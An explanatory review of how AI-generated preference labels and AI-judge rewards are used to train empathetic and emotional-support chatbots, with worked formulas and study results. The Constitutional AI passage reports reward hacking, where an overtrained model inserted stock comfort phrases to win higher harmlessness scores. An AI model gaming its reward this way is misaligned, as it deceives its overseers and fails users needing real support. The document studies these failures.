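# AI-generated preference feedback for training empathetic dialogue models: methods, agreement with human labels, and risks

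## What is AI preference feedback, and what counts as empathy in a reply?

AI preference feedback is a method of training language models in which one model judges another's replies, a job people did first. The judging model reads a message and two possible replies and marks one as better. Training then makes replies of that kind more likely. Developers have applied the method to empathetic dialogue models, which are chatbots meant to recognise what a person feels and show this in their replies, in settings from small talk to mental health support.

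In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has failed her driving test for the third time and that her brother keeps joking about it. The chatbot drafts two replies. Reply A reads: "Three times, and then the jokes on top. That sounds humiliating. Which of the two hurts more tonight?" Reply B reads: "Most people pass in the end. Book some extra lessons and practise the parts you failed." A human or AI judge compares them and picks A. The message and its two replies, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected, form a preference pair. Training on tens of thousands of these pairs can change how a model replies to every user, though a single pair has little effect.

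### From a label to a changed model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure into three phases. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies. In the second, developers have this model write two replies to each of many messages, ask people which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, a network that takes a message and a reply and outputs a single score. In the third, the dialogue model, now called the policy, writes new replies, and reinforcement learning trains it to write replies that score higher.

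Getting from picks to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so a judge should pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 11 and 10 also give 0.73 because only the gap counts, so the scores have no natural zero. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The reward model learns by adjusting its scores to make the recorded picks more probable. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen reply 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point lower. A reward of 4 means only that the model ranks a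 reply above one that scores 3 for the same message, not that the reply is empathetic.

The reward model has learned from the SFT model's replies, so its scores become unreliable for text that looks very different. A policy trained only to maximize the score would start to produce such text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model, with a coefficient, β, that sets the penalty's strength.

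Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm for this last phase. The policy generates a batch of replies, and a second network, the value function, estimates the reward the policy would usually get on each message. PPO then makes replies more probable if they score above this estimate and less probable if they score below it. It also removes any incentive to shift a word's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, often 20%, so that a few scores that are high by chance can't ruin the model.

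Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. The policy generates several replies to the same message, and each reply's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 3, 5, 5 and 7, the best reply gets +1.41, the worst gets −1.41 and the middle two get 0. If a judge gives every reply in the group the same score, as can easily happen on a coarse scale, the policy learns nothing from that group.

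Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalized objective above, whose best solution has a known form: take each reply's probability under the reference model (usually the SFT model), multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the message. Bradley–Terry compares two replies to one message, so the extra term cancels, and the policy can serve as its own reward model. What remains is a loss on preference pairs:

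$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the message, y_w the chosen reply and y_l the rejected one, and s(y) is the reward that the policy implicitly assigns to a reply y. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters θ, gives to reply y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the frozen reference model. β has the same role as before, σ is the same function as in Bradley–Terry, and 𝔼 averages over all the pairs. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of reply A and halves that of reply B. With β at 0.1, the input to σ is 0.14 and its output is 0.53, so the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the policy still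 ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its parameters.

Nothing in these formulas records who picked A, or why.

### When a model gives the label

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model instead of a person picks the better reply, and the rest of the training method stays the same. Researchers often use the name loosely to include DPO on AI labels. To produce such labels, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave a language model instructions, a text and two candidate responses numbered 1 and 2, then measured the probability that the model would continue with "1" or with "2". The order of the candidates affects language models' choices, especially those of small models, so the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If reply A gets 0.85 when it comes first and 0.65 when it comes second, its label is 0.75.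 Training can therefore use the model's degree of confidence, which a crowdworker's click doesn't record.

AI labels also differ from human labels in meaning, because a person's choice is evidence of what that person liked, while an AI label is evidence of what a model predicts should follow a particular written instruction. How often the two agree has to be measured separately for each quality being judged.

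The best-known early use of AI labels was to make a chatbot harmless rather than empathetic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted a chatbot that declines harmful requests without becoming evasive, but their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Human feedback also took tens of thousands of labels, too many for anyone to read through and work out their combined effect. The team wrote 16 short principles instead. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers using those principles, and the developers fine-tuned on the rewrites. A feedback model then chose the less harmful of two answers using a randomly drawn principle. This gave 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

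Crowdworkers, who had no part in the AI labels, judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm. Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions rather than from the AI labels. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the human labels dated from a period when workers favoured evasion.

When Bai and colleagues trained the model in that project for too long, it began adding stock comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its answers to most hostile prompts. It offered a version of this to someone who had asked whether white people are superior to other races. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The judge was scoring replies for harmlessness, and the model got higher scores by imitating warmth.

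*Constitutional AI* did not compare AI and human labels with everything else held equal. Lee and colleagues came closer, on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took AI labels from a large model, PaLM 2 L, and human labels from existing datasets, then trained policies from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI feedback (RLAIF) to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) baseline 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the policy trained on human feedback (RLHF). When the two were compared directly, evaluators preferred RLAIF on 50% of summaries and 52% of helpful dialogues, neither distinguishable from a tie. On the harmless dialogue task, they rated 88% of RLAIF replies harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. Both trained policies wrote longer responses than the baseline, which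 may have inflated their results, but they stayed ahead of it after a correction for length.

The AI labels behind these ties agreed with human preferences only moderately, matching them in 78% of summary pairs and 69% of helpful-dialogue pairs with the best prompts. Human annotators of summaries agree with one another 73–77% of the time. A policy can evidently learn well from labels with many errors, presumably because scattered errors cancel out over thousands of pairs. Errors that all lean one way don't cancel out, so a judge that always picks the gushing reply could agree with people on most pairs and still train the policy to gush.

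Lee and colleagues also tested a variant without a reward model, using the judge's own rating from 1 to 10 as the reward. This variant beat SFT 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. In the dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. They estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. They also warned that a labelling model's biases can pass into the policy and grow, and said that trained human experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine.

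It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the preference step. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that common open-source recipes trained models to imitate replies from a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and then used preference labels from a stronger one, GPT-4. The improvement might therefore have come from using GPT-4 at all, rather than from the preference step. To test this, they fine-tuned several base models on GPT-4's replies to the same instructions, with no preference step. Every model matched or beat its counterpart trained with the full RLAIF procedure. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. When the strong model both wrote the example replies and labelled the pairs, the preference step added little or nothing.

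The same model acted as critic and evaluator in these tests, so the scores are weak evidence of what people would prefer. This overlap should have favoured RLAIF, which trains a policy towards the preferences that the test measures, but plain imitation still did about as well. A toy simulation in the paper suggests that RLAIF is limited when a weak policy writes both candidate replies, because even a perfect judge can then only choose between two mediocre ones, and the policy is never trained on an excellent one.

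The experiments covered general instructions and models from early 2024, and the team did not claim that AI feedback must fail. Given their result, though, an empathy study that reports warmer replies after training on GPT-4's labels needs to compare its model with one trained only to imitate GPT-4's replies.

### What a judge of empathy should look for

None of these experiments asked a judge about empathy, and the word covers several things. *Large Language Models and Empathy* (Sorin, Brin and colleagues, 2024) gives the common division into cognitive empathy, the ability to understand another person's feelings, and affective empathy, the ability to feel emotion in response to them. A written reply can display understanding and claim a feeling, but it cannot show that anyone had that feeling. The review found elements of cognitive empathy only in language models, based on 12 studies, all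 from 2023. Those studies scored empathy on different scales (0 to 2, 1 to 5 and up to 4), and one used a psychological test of emotional awareness, so their scores cannot be compared.

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPITOME, a scheme that defines empathy by features a reader can point to in a text. The team worked with clinical psychologists to adapt it from older scales designed for face-to-face therapy. The scheme has three mechanisms, and annotators grade each one as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). The examples below are replies to a person who has written that an anxiety attack is coming on.

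| Mechanism | What the reply does | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings or experience | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings and experiences that the person has not stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

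Under EPITOME, advice or information alone counts as no empathy, so Reply B would score zero on all three mechanisms. Reply A names a specific feeling and asks a specific question, so it scores as a strong interpretation and a strong exploration but has no emotional reaction. A third reply, "Oh no, I feel so sad for you!", would score as a strong emotional reaction with no interpretation or exploration. EPITOME does not specify how to weight the mechanisms against each other, so any judge choosing between this reply and Reply A applies its own weighting, stated or not.

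Eight crowdworkers, trained by phone and on practice posts, labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and responses from Reddit and the support platform TalkLife. Their average agreement was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people can apply the EPITOME scheme fairly consistently. But the scheme was made for human supporters. It also counts describing a similar experience of one's own, such as having anxiety attacks, as a strong interpretation, and a chatbot would have to make that experience up.

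The choice of definition has measurable effects. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on each of 18 empathy-related prediction tasks and tested whether that training helped with each of the others. How finely a task defined empathy and how directly its labels followed from that definition predicted the benefit better than sample size or text similarity did. Tasks that label specific components of empathy helped with others more often than tasks that use a single broad rating. The classifiers were small, and two of the researchers rated the definitions themselves, so the finding may not carry over to large models acting as judges. It is still a reason to distrust instructions to pick the more empathetic reply without a definition of empathy.

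In 1981, the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard described empathy as a cycle that involves both people in a conversation. In the first step, resonation, the supporter inwardly grasps what the other person is going through. In the second, expression, the supporter puts that understanding into words. The third is reception, which *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) describes as whether the person perceives the reply as supportive and suited to their inner needs. The cycle can fail at any step. A supporter may understand but express it clumsily, or express it well to someone who hears condescension. *PERM* (2026), a framework for scoring empathetic replies, is based on this cycle. It uses a language model to score all three steps, so its reception score is a prediction of how a user would take the reply, made without asking any user.

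Expressed empathy is what a third party can find in the text of a reply, perceived empathy is what the recipient reports having felt, and benefit is whether the recipient ends up better off. EPITOME measures expressed empathy. The EPITOME team acknowledged that expressed and perceived empathy can differ, but settled for measuring expressed empathy because asking people in distress for ratings is difficult and ethically risky. They cited psychotherapy research in which expressed empathy correlates strongly with good outcomes. That research concerns human therapists, and extending it to chatbots is an assumption.

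Even careful writers can confuse who rated a reply. Sorin and colleagues write that patients preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' answers in 78.6% of cases, but their table lists health care professionals as the raters. If the table is correct, the figure reflects professionals' preferences and doesn't show how patients received the answers.

### Two datasets behind much of the work

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of 24,850 short conversations averaging 4.3 messages each. The 810 US crowdworkers who wrote them chose from 32 emotion words, from "proud" to "devastated". One worker described a situation in which they had felt that emotion, then talked about it with a second worker, who saw neither the word nor the description. Human evaluators judged models trained on these conversations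 to be more empathetic than models trained only on internet conversation. However, the listeners had no training in support, and many replied with little more than "I'm sorry to hear that."

ESConv aims at emotional support, a wider task that includes empathy. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) adapted a counselling theory into three stages: exploring the problem, comforting the person and helping them act. Supporters labelled each of their messages with one of eight strategies, such as reflecting feelings, self-disclosure or giving suggestions. Reply B scores nothing in EPITOME, but it would be a legitimate suggestion in ESConv after the exploring and comforting stages. According to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), the version in current use has 1,300 dialogues, and 17.7% of the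 supporters' turns combine two or more strategies.

Of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters for ESConv, 425 passed the training. They were still crowdworkers, not counsellors, and *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) cautions that they talk like peers. They share stories about themselves and make small talk, which professional norms discourage. A model that imitates ESConv also learns these habits.

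ESConv is unusual in having evidence on all three quantities. Its strategy labels describe what the supporter expressed. After each chat, help-seekers rated the supporter's empathy and understanding, which measures perceived empathy. They also rated the intensity of their own negative emotion before and after the chat, which gives a short-term measure of benefit. Liu and colleagues then used a drop of at least one point in that intensity as a criterion for a high-quality conversation. This is a reasonable way to collect good examples, but the improvement recorded in the dataset cannot show that the strategies work, because conversations were selected for it.

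Both datasets contain one human reply per turn, as a demonstration, which suits supervised fine-tuning. Preference training needs a second reply to the same message and a judge to choose between them.

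## How are AI-labelled pairs of replies made, and do they improve empathetic responses?

To make preference pairs without human annotators, developers usually have one or more models write several replies to the same message, and an AI judge scores them. The developers pair the best reply with the worst, discard the pair if the two scores are close, and train the dialogue model on the remaining pairs, most often with DPO. Most studies that have tried this for emotional support report that AI judges and small panels of people prefer the trained model's replies to those of a comparison model. It is less clear whether the replies are more empathetic, because the judges score several qualities at once. Empathy accounts for only a seventh of the score in one of the main datasets and a tenth in another.

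### From several attempts to one pair

*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) documents the steps in unusual detail. Its target is attributional reframing, a technique from cognitive therapy, rather than empathy itself. People prone to depression tend to attribute bad events to causes that are internal, lasting and general. Reframing offers an explanation that is external, temporary or specific instead. The woman who failed her driving test might write, "I failed because I'm useless at everything and always will be." A reframed version could be, "It was the busiest roundabout in town, and I haven't practised it enough yet." Reframing rewrites the person's own account, whereas an empathetic reply addresses the person.

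The base model writes several rewrites at a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and near 0 the rewrites would be almost identical, leaving no useful differences to grade. An evaluator model then grades each rewrite from 1 to 5 on four scales: how far the explanation shifts, how well it avoids catastrophizing, how coherent it is, and how constructively it copes with the problem. The rewrite with the highest average grade becomes the chosen one and the rewrite with the lowest becomes the rejected one, with ties broken at random.

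Pairs must then pass two filters. The first requires their scores to differ by at least 0.5, or two grade points in total across the four scales. If five rewrites score 4.50, 4.25, 3.75, 3.00 and 2.75, the first and last form a pair. If all five score 4.25 or 4.50, the message yields no pair. The second filter removes pairs with nearly identical wording, because a half-point gap between rewrites that differ by a word or two probably reflects inconsistent judging. It uses ROUGE-L, a measure of how long a sequence of words two texts share in the same order, with a cutoff of 0.95, where 1 means identical.

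Requiring a minimum gap between the two replies' scores protects well against random error, because it removes pairs that the judge might label the other way on a second try. It doesn't reduce consistent bias, and can even concentrate it in the pairs that remain. For example, if a judge scores longer replies higher, the pairs with the largest difference in length are the most likely to meet the minimum gap.

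Zhou and colleagues trained two small open models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Gemma 3 4B, with DPO on the surviving pairs. On the hardest of their three tasks, turning lasting causes into temporary ones, the average coping grade rose from 3.00 to 4.14. As a control, which many studies omit, they also trained DeepSeek-R1-8B to imitate the chosen rewrites without seeing the rejected ones. Imitation raised the coping grade by 0.15 and lowered coherence by 0.19, while DPO raised the coping grade by 0.70 and coherence by 0.08.

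This seems to conflict with the finding of Sharma, Keh and colleagues that plain imitation of GPT-4 did as well as the full RLAIF procedure. The results probably differ because imitating GPT-4 gives a weaker model examples that are better than its own work, while the chosen rewrites here were only the best of the base models' own attempts.

Another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, graded that comparison on the same four scales used to produce the labels, so the result isn't independent of them. The team therefore ran a blind comparison of 100 pairs in which the judges did not see the scales. A domain expert preferred the DPO model's version in 84 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred it in 79. One expert's judgement is limited evidence, but it didn't rely on the scales used for labelling. Zhou and colleagues also warn that forced reframing can invalidate the experience of people who face real adversity.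 None of the four scales directly measures whether the new explanation is true.

### Professional principles, applied by GPT-4o

In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) released PsyCoPref, a counselling dataset of about 36,000 pairs made by a similar procedure. They gathered 26,483 client messages from public datasets, on subjects from anxiety and grief to conflicts at work. For each message, they drew four models at random from a pool of 20 and prompted each to answer as a psychotherapist. The pool ranged from 3-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o, so the four replies could differ widely in quality.

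Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for judging replies. A good reply shows empathy, fits the client's particular situation, is clear and concise, avoids harm, encourages self-exploration, supports the client's autonomy, and suits the client's stage of change. (Someone unsure whether to stop drinking needs different help from someone six months sober.) GPT-4o, rather than the experts, rated all four replies from 1 to 5 on each principle, and each reply's score was the average of its seven ratings. A reply can therefore be chosen over a more empathetic one if higher ratings for clarity or autonomy make up the difference.

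The team kept every pair with a gap of at least 1 point for training, which gave 34,329 pairs. They set aside 3,291 messages for testing and paired only the best reply with the worst, again with a gap of at least 1 point. This left 2,324 test pairs.

Two professional psychotherapists then labelled 200 random pairs. They agreed with each other on 174 (87%). One agreed with GPT-4o on 184 and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%, so GPT-4o agreed with the therapists about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good result, but the therapists worked from the same seven principles as GPT-4o, so it is better evidence that GPT-4o applied the principles correctly than that the principles are sound. The minimum gap had also already removed the closely matched pairs, on which people and models are most likely to disagree.

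Reward models trained on PsyCoPref picked the reply labelled as better in about 98% of test pairs. The best existing reward model in the comparison scored 87.3%, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompted as a judge scored 88.2%. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and test pairs, and therapists agree with its labels in 88.5% of cases. The reward models that reach 98% therefore match GPT-4o's labels more closely than therapists do.

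The counselling labels work better when added to general preference labels than when used alone. With 10,000 training examples, a reward model trained only on PsyCoPref scored 74.5% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. A model trained on general preferences scored 88.8%, and one trained on an equal mixture of the two scored 89.6%.

The researchers then trained two Llama models, once with ordinary DPO on the finished pairs and once over repeated rounds, with new pairs from the model's own replies. GPT-4o compared the models' replies to the test messages with its own.

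| Model | Win rate against GPT-4o, free length | Win rate, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, untrained | 28.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3B, DPO | 58.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3B, repeated rounds | 69.4% | 46.4% |
| Llama 8B, untrained | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Llama 8B, repeated rounds | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Length explains a good part of the lead over GPT-4o. With ordinary DPO, the 8B model wins 73% of comparisons with no length limit and about half when its replies are limited to GPT-4o's length. Length doesn't explain the whole gain from training, since the untrained model wins only 18.5% under the same limit.

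GPT-4o supplied the labels, served as the opponent and judged the replies by the same principles, so these win rates are far from independent. Any bias towards its own writing would have lowered the trained models' win rates, while training towards its scores would have raised them, and the net effect is unknown. The two therapists provided more useful evidence by comparing 200 pairs of replies in shuffled order. They made the same choice as GPT-4o in 82.5% of cases and preferred the 8B model from the repeated rounds overall, both when reply length was unrestricted and when it was matched. When length was unrestricted, however, they found the model's replies less clear than GPT-4o's. Zhang and colleagues did not report a model trained only to imitate the chosen replies, so it is unknown how much the rejected replies contributed.

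One of their showcase examples illustrates the kind of reply that the labelling favours. A client describes growing paranoia, including fears that relatives want to kill them and that someone has poisoned their food. The trained model's reply, which the researchers present as the better one, is longer and warmer than GPT-4o's, acknowledges the fear in more detail and invites the client to explore it. Neither reply mentions a psychiatric assessment, and none of the seven principles directly covers that kind of clinical judgement. The team intends the model to draft replies for therapists to review, not to answer clients by itself.

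### Searching a conversation for pairs

PsyCoPref covers single replies to single messages. In a longer conversation, a supporter also has to decide when to ask, comfort or advise, and the benefit of a good decision may appear only several turns later. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs by exploring how conversations could continue. They started with 100 conversations from ExTES, a dataset of emotional-support chats generated by language models, and expanded each into a tree whose branches are different support strategies at the same turn.

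GPT-4o-mini played every part: the person in distress, the supporter, a rater of strategies, and the judge. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, is best known from programs that play Go. At each step it follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{N + 1}$$

Q is the branch's average reward so far, and P is the strategy rater's rating of it. N is the number of visits to the branch, and N_parent is the number of visits to the point it grows from. The constant c, set to 1, controls how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. At the end of the path, the supporter writes a reply with a new strategy and the simulated person answers. The conversation then continues for a few turns, with the supporter using the top-rated strategy each time. The judge scores the supporter's turns, and their average reward is used to update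 Q for every branch on the path.

The judge gives each turn 0 to 4 points for empathy (E), information (I), human-likeness (H) and strategy (S). With the study's settings, the reward is

$$R = \frac{E + I + H + 7S}{10} - 3$$

Strategy thus has seven times the weight of empathy. Suppose two turns both score 3 for information and human-likeness. One with 4 for empathy and 2 for strategy gets −0.6, while one with 2 for empathy and 4 for strategy gets 0.6. A reply counts as preferred only if it belongs to a complete conversation in which every turn has a Q above 0.5. Alternatives at the same point with a Q below 0.5 become the rejected replies. Unlike PsyCoPref, this rule sets no minimum gap, so a reply with a Q of 0.51 can be paired with one at 0.49.

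The search turned the 100 conversations into 423, with 3,113 preferred supporter turns and 8,157 rejected ones. The preferred turns are 27% longer on average. When three crowdworkers compared 100 pairs, they favoured the preferred reply on strategy in 61% of judgements and the rejected one in 15%. On empathy, they favoured the preferred reply in 46% and the rejected one in 33%. The pairs are therefore weak labels of empathy, which is roughly what one would expect from the reward formula.

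Zhao and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), and compared them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a subset of the same data. They measured how often each model picked the reference strategy, using an F1 score from 0 to 100 that gives all strategies equal weight. With a lightweight form of fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B improved modestly from a low base of 29.8 to 31.3 with SFT and 34.5 with DPO. SFT also concentrated the model's choices much more heavily on a few strategies, while DPO did not. The difference was larger in human evaluation, where three crowdworkers who had no part in GPT-4o-mini's labels judged each item. For sensitivity to emotional cues, they preferred the DPO model in 61% of judgements and the SFT model in 22%.

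### Separating the strategy from the wording

Each reply in these pairs combines a strategy with text, and DPO lowers the probability of both in the rejected reply. Suppose the chatbot answers the woman with the driving test by reflecting her feelings, which is the right strategy, but uses a stock phrase. If that reply is rejected, the policy also learns to reflect feelings less often. To avoid this, *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to pick the strategy and a second to write a reply that fits it, each trained on its own pairs.

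The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on ESConv, had both models produce strategies and replies for its conversations, and paired these with what the human supporter had done. The human side of each pair is always the chosen one. A language model, prompted with examples of errors that three psychologists had annotated, decided only which pairs to keep. It kept a pair of replies if the human's was free of the listed errors and the model's showed one of them: a lack of empathy (4,371 pairs), a move to advice before acknowledging the feeling (3,600), or a template phrase (3,916). This gave 11,887 reply pairs and 21,370 strategy pairs.

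The labels therefore reflect the crowdworkers' habit of talking about themselves. In one strategy pair, the help-seeker asks whether the supporter does anything to stay motivated. The label marks self-disclosure as right and a question as wrong, though a chatbot has no routine to disclose. The chosen replies are also 49% longer than the rejected ones.

GPT-4.1 mini scored 100 replies from each model on a scale from 0 to 5. These are the results for Llama, with strategy bias as a measure of how strongly the model favours some strategies over others (lower is better):

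| Llama 3.1 8B | Empathy | Fluency | Strategy bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.36 | 4.35 | 1.03 |
| Untrained, prompted to consider the user's emotion first | 2.56 | 3.24 | 1.86 |
| SFT, one model | 2.22 | 3.31 | 0.26 |
| DPO, one model | 2.41 | 3.41 | 0.28 |
| SFT, two models | 2.39 | 3.87 | 0.23 |
| DPO, two models | 2.64 | 3.81 | 0.15 |

The separate DPO models do best on empathy and strategy bias, but prompting alone brings the untrained model within 0.08 points of the best empathy score. Fine-tuning a single model on crowdworkers' conversations made its replies less empathetic and much less fluent, so part of DPO's improvement came from reversing that damage. The judge also saw the human supporter's real reply as a reference, which should favour models trained on such replies.

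Three licensed psychology experts, working independently of the AI labels, preferred the two-model version of DPO to the one-model version on empathy and the three other qualities they rated. Their agreement with one another was moderate, and the comparison did not include the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to check the trained models' replies for psychological errors. It classified at most 27% of the replies as error-free, about 7 percentage points more than after SFT.

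In a side experiment, *DecoupledESC* trained single models on pairs in which the rejected reply was bad in both strategy and wording, then added other kinds of pairs. Adding pairs whose rejected reply had the right strategy but poor wording raised Qwen's empathy score from 2.34 to 2.53. Adding pairs whose rejected reply had good wording but the wrong strategy lowered it to 2.17, presumably because DPO was then training the model away from well-written replies. Llama's scores moved in the same directions, but by less.

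### Pairs that need no judge

Some developers label the replies in a pair by how they were produced, without using a judge. EmPO, a preference-training method for empathetic replies, pairs replies suited to opposite emotions. For the woman with the driving test, the chosen reply would respond to sadness or shame, and the rejected one would suit good news. In a study of healthcare dialogue, the chosen reply is a more soothing rewrite of a doctor's answer, and the rejected reply is the original.

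These preferences are synthetic because the label comes from the rule for building the pair, regardless of what the two replies contain. No person or model compares the replies, although a language model may write one of them. The developers assume that, in every pair, a reply that matches the person's emotion is better than one that doesn't, or that a soothing answer is better than a plain one.

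An AI judge can misread a pair, favour whichever reply comes first, or score both the same. A construction rule avoids these problems but mislabels pairs wherever its assumption fails. For example, a doctor who writes "Go to the emergency department now" has probably chosen the better wording, but the rule would still label a gentler version as better. If the gentler version also leaves out a warning, a model trained on the pair learns the omission along with the tone.

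| Kind of pair | What it can teach | What else the policy may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of several replies, scored by an AI judge | Differences of degree between plausible replies | The judge's tastes, including a taste for length |
| Human reply over a model's faulty one | To avoid specific errors that the model makes | The habits of the human writers |
| Replies with opposite emotions | To match the feeling in the message | Little about which of two fitting replies is better |
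| Soothing rewrite over the doctor's original | A gentler tone for similar content | The rewriting model's style, and any loss of information |

In the driving-test example, an opposite-emotion pair could train a policy not to congratulate the woman, but it couldn't train the policy to prefer "That sounds humiliating" to "I'm sorry to hear that", because both replies suit the emotion. Distinguishing those two requires a judge or a rule about wording, such as the one against template phrases.

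Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches fairly directly, and the search with its judge gave better results on two of the three models. They replaced the low-scoring rejected replies from their search with replies that used randomly chosen strategies, and paired these with the original reply, although no judge had found them worse. The strategy score fell from 35.8 to 29.9 on Gemma 2 9B, below that of the untrained model, and from 34.5 to 31.8 on Llama. On Qwen it hardly changed, from 23.2 to 22.9, and a version of the score that weights strategies by frequency was slightly higher with random rejections.

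### Professional examples without preferences

Better examples are an alternative to preference training. *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes YuanChat, a pair of Chinese-language models for emotional support. Its first method is supervised fine-tuning on 104,897 counsellor turns from anonymized real sessions. The second, "empathy alignment", is applied when the model replies. The system predicts the person's emotion and a suitable strategy, retrieves similar counsellor replies from a hand-labelled collection, and adds them to the prompt. Despite the word "alignment" in the title, neither method uses preference pairs.

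Eight clinical experts rated how well the replies attuned to the person's feelings. Fine-tuning raised the average rating for one of the two models, built on Huozi 3.5, from 0.33 to 1.28. The difference between this model's replies and the counsellors' own was not statistically significant, but this does not show that they were equal. Retrieving three examples raised an automatic score for empathic expression from 0.68 to 0.79 without further training. Because human counsellors supplied the training examples and clinicians rated the replies, the expert ratings do not depend on an AI judge's assessment of empathy.

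The AI-labelled studies above did not compare their models with one trained on professionals' replies. Their imitation baselines, where they had any, were trained on replies from crowdworkers or other models. Real sessions are hard to obtain because clients' conversations are private, which is also why Zhang and colleagues built PsyCoPref from model-written replies.

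## Can a model's empathy score serve directly as the training reward?

Most of the studies above used an AI judge's scores only to build preference pairs. Developers can also use the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, as Lee and colleagues did for summaries and general dialogue. Training on an empathy score this way reliably raises the score, but it is less certain that replies become more empathetic, because language models often both supply the reward and judge the result. The best human evidence is a 68-person study in *PERM*, which had mixed results.

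Using the score directly as the reward can also make the judge's errors more harmful. With fixed preference pairs, the policy learns only from existing replies, but in reinforcement learning it keeps generating new ones and will produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

### Classifiers as the reward

Early versions used small trained classifiers. In PARTNER (2021), Ashish Sharma and colleagues, several of whom had built EPITOME, took the reward from fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text. When the *PERM* team later trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this kind of reward, the model's warmth score rose from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20 on a test of emotional intelligence, but its overall score fell from 60.1 to 59.7 out of 100.

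Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, chose a different target. Their method, EmpRL, rewards a reply for showing the same level of empathy as a human reply to the same message. They trained three classifiers on 3,084 Reddit pairs that EPITOME's crowdworkers had labelled, one classifier for each of the scheme's three mechanisms. The classifiers grade both the human listener's reply and the policy's reply as absent, weak or strong on each mechanism, and the reward is

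$$R = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{3} \text{CrossEntropy}(\hat{l}_i,\, l_i)\Big)$$

Here l_i is the human reply's level on mechanism i, and l̂_i is the classifier's prediction for the policy's reply. The reward equals the product of the three probabilities that the classifiers, applied to the policy's reply, assign to the human reply's levels. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the reward is 0.50.

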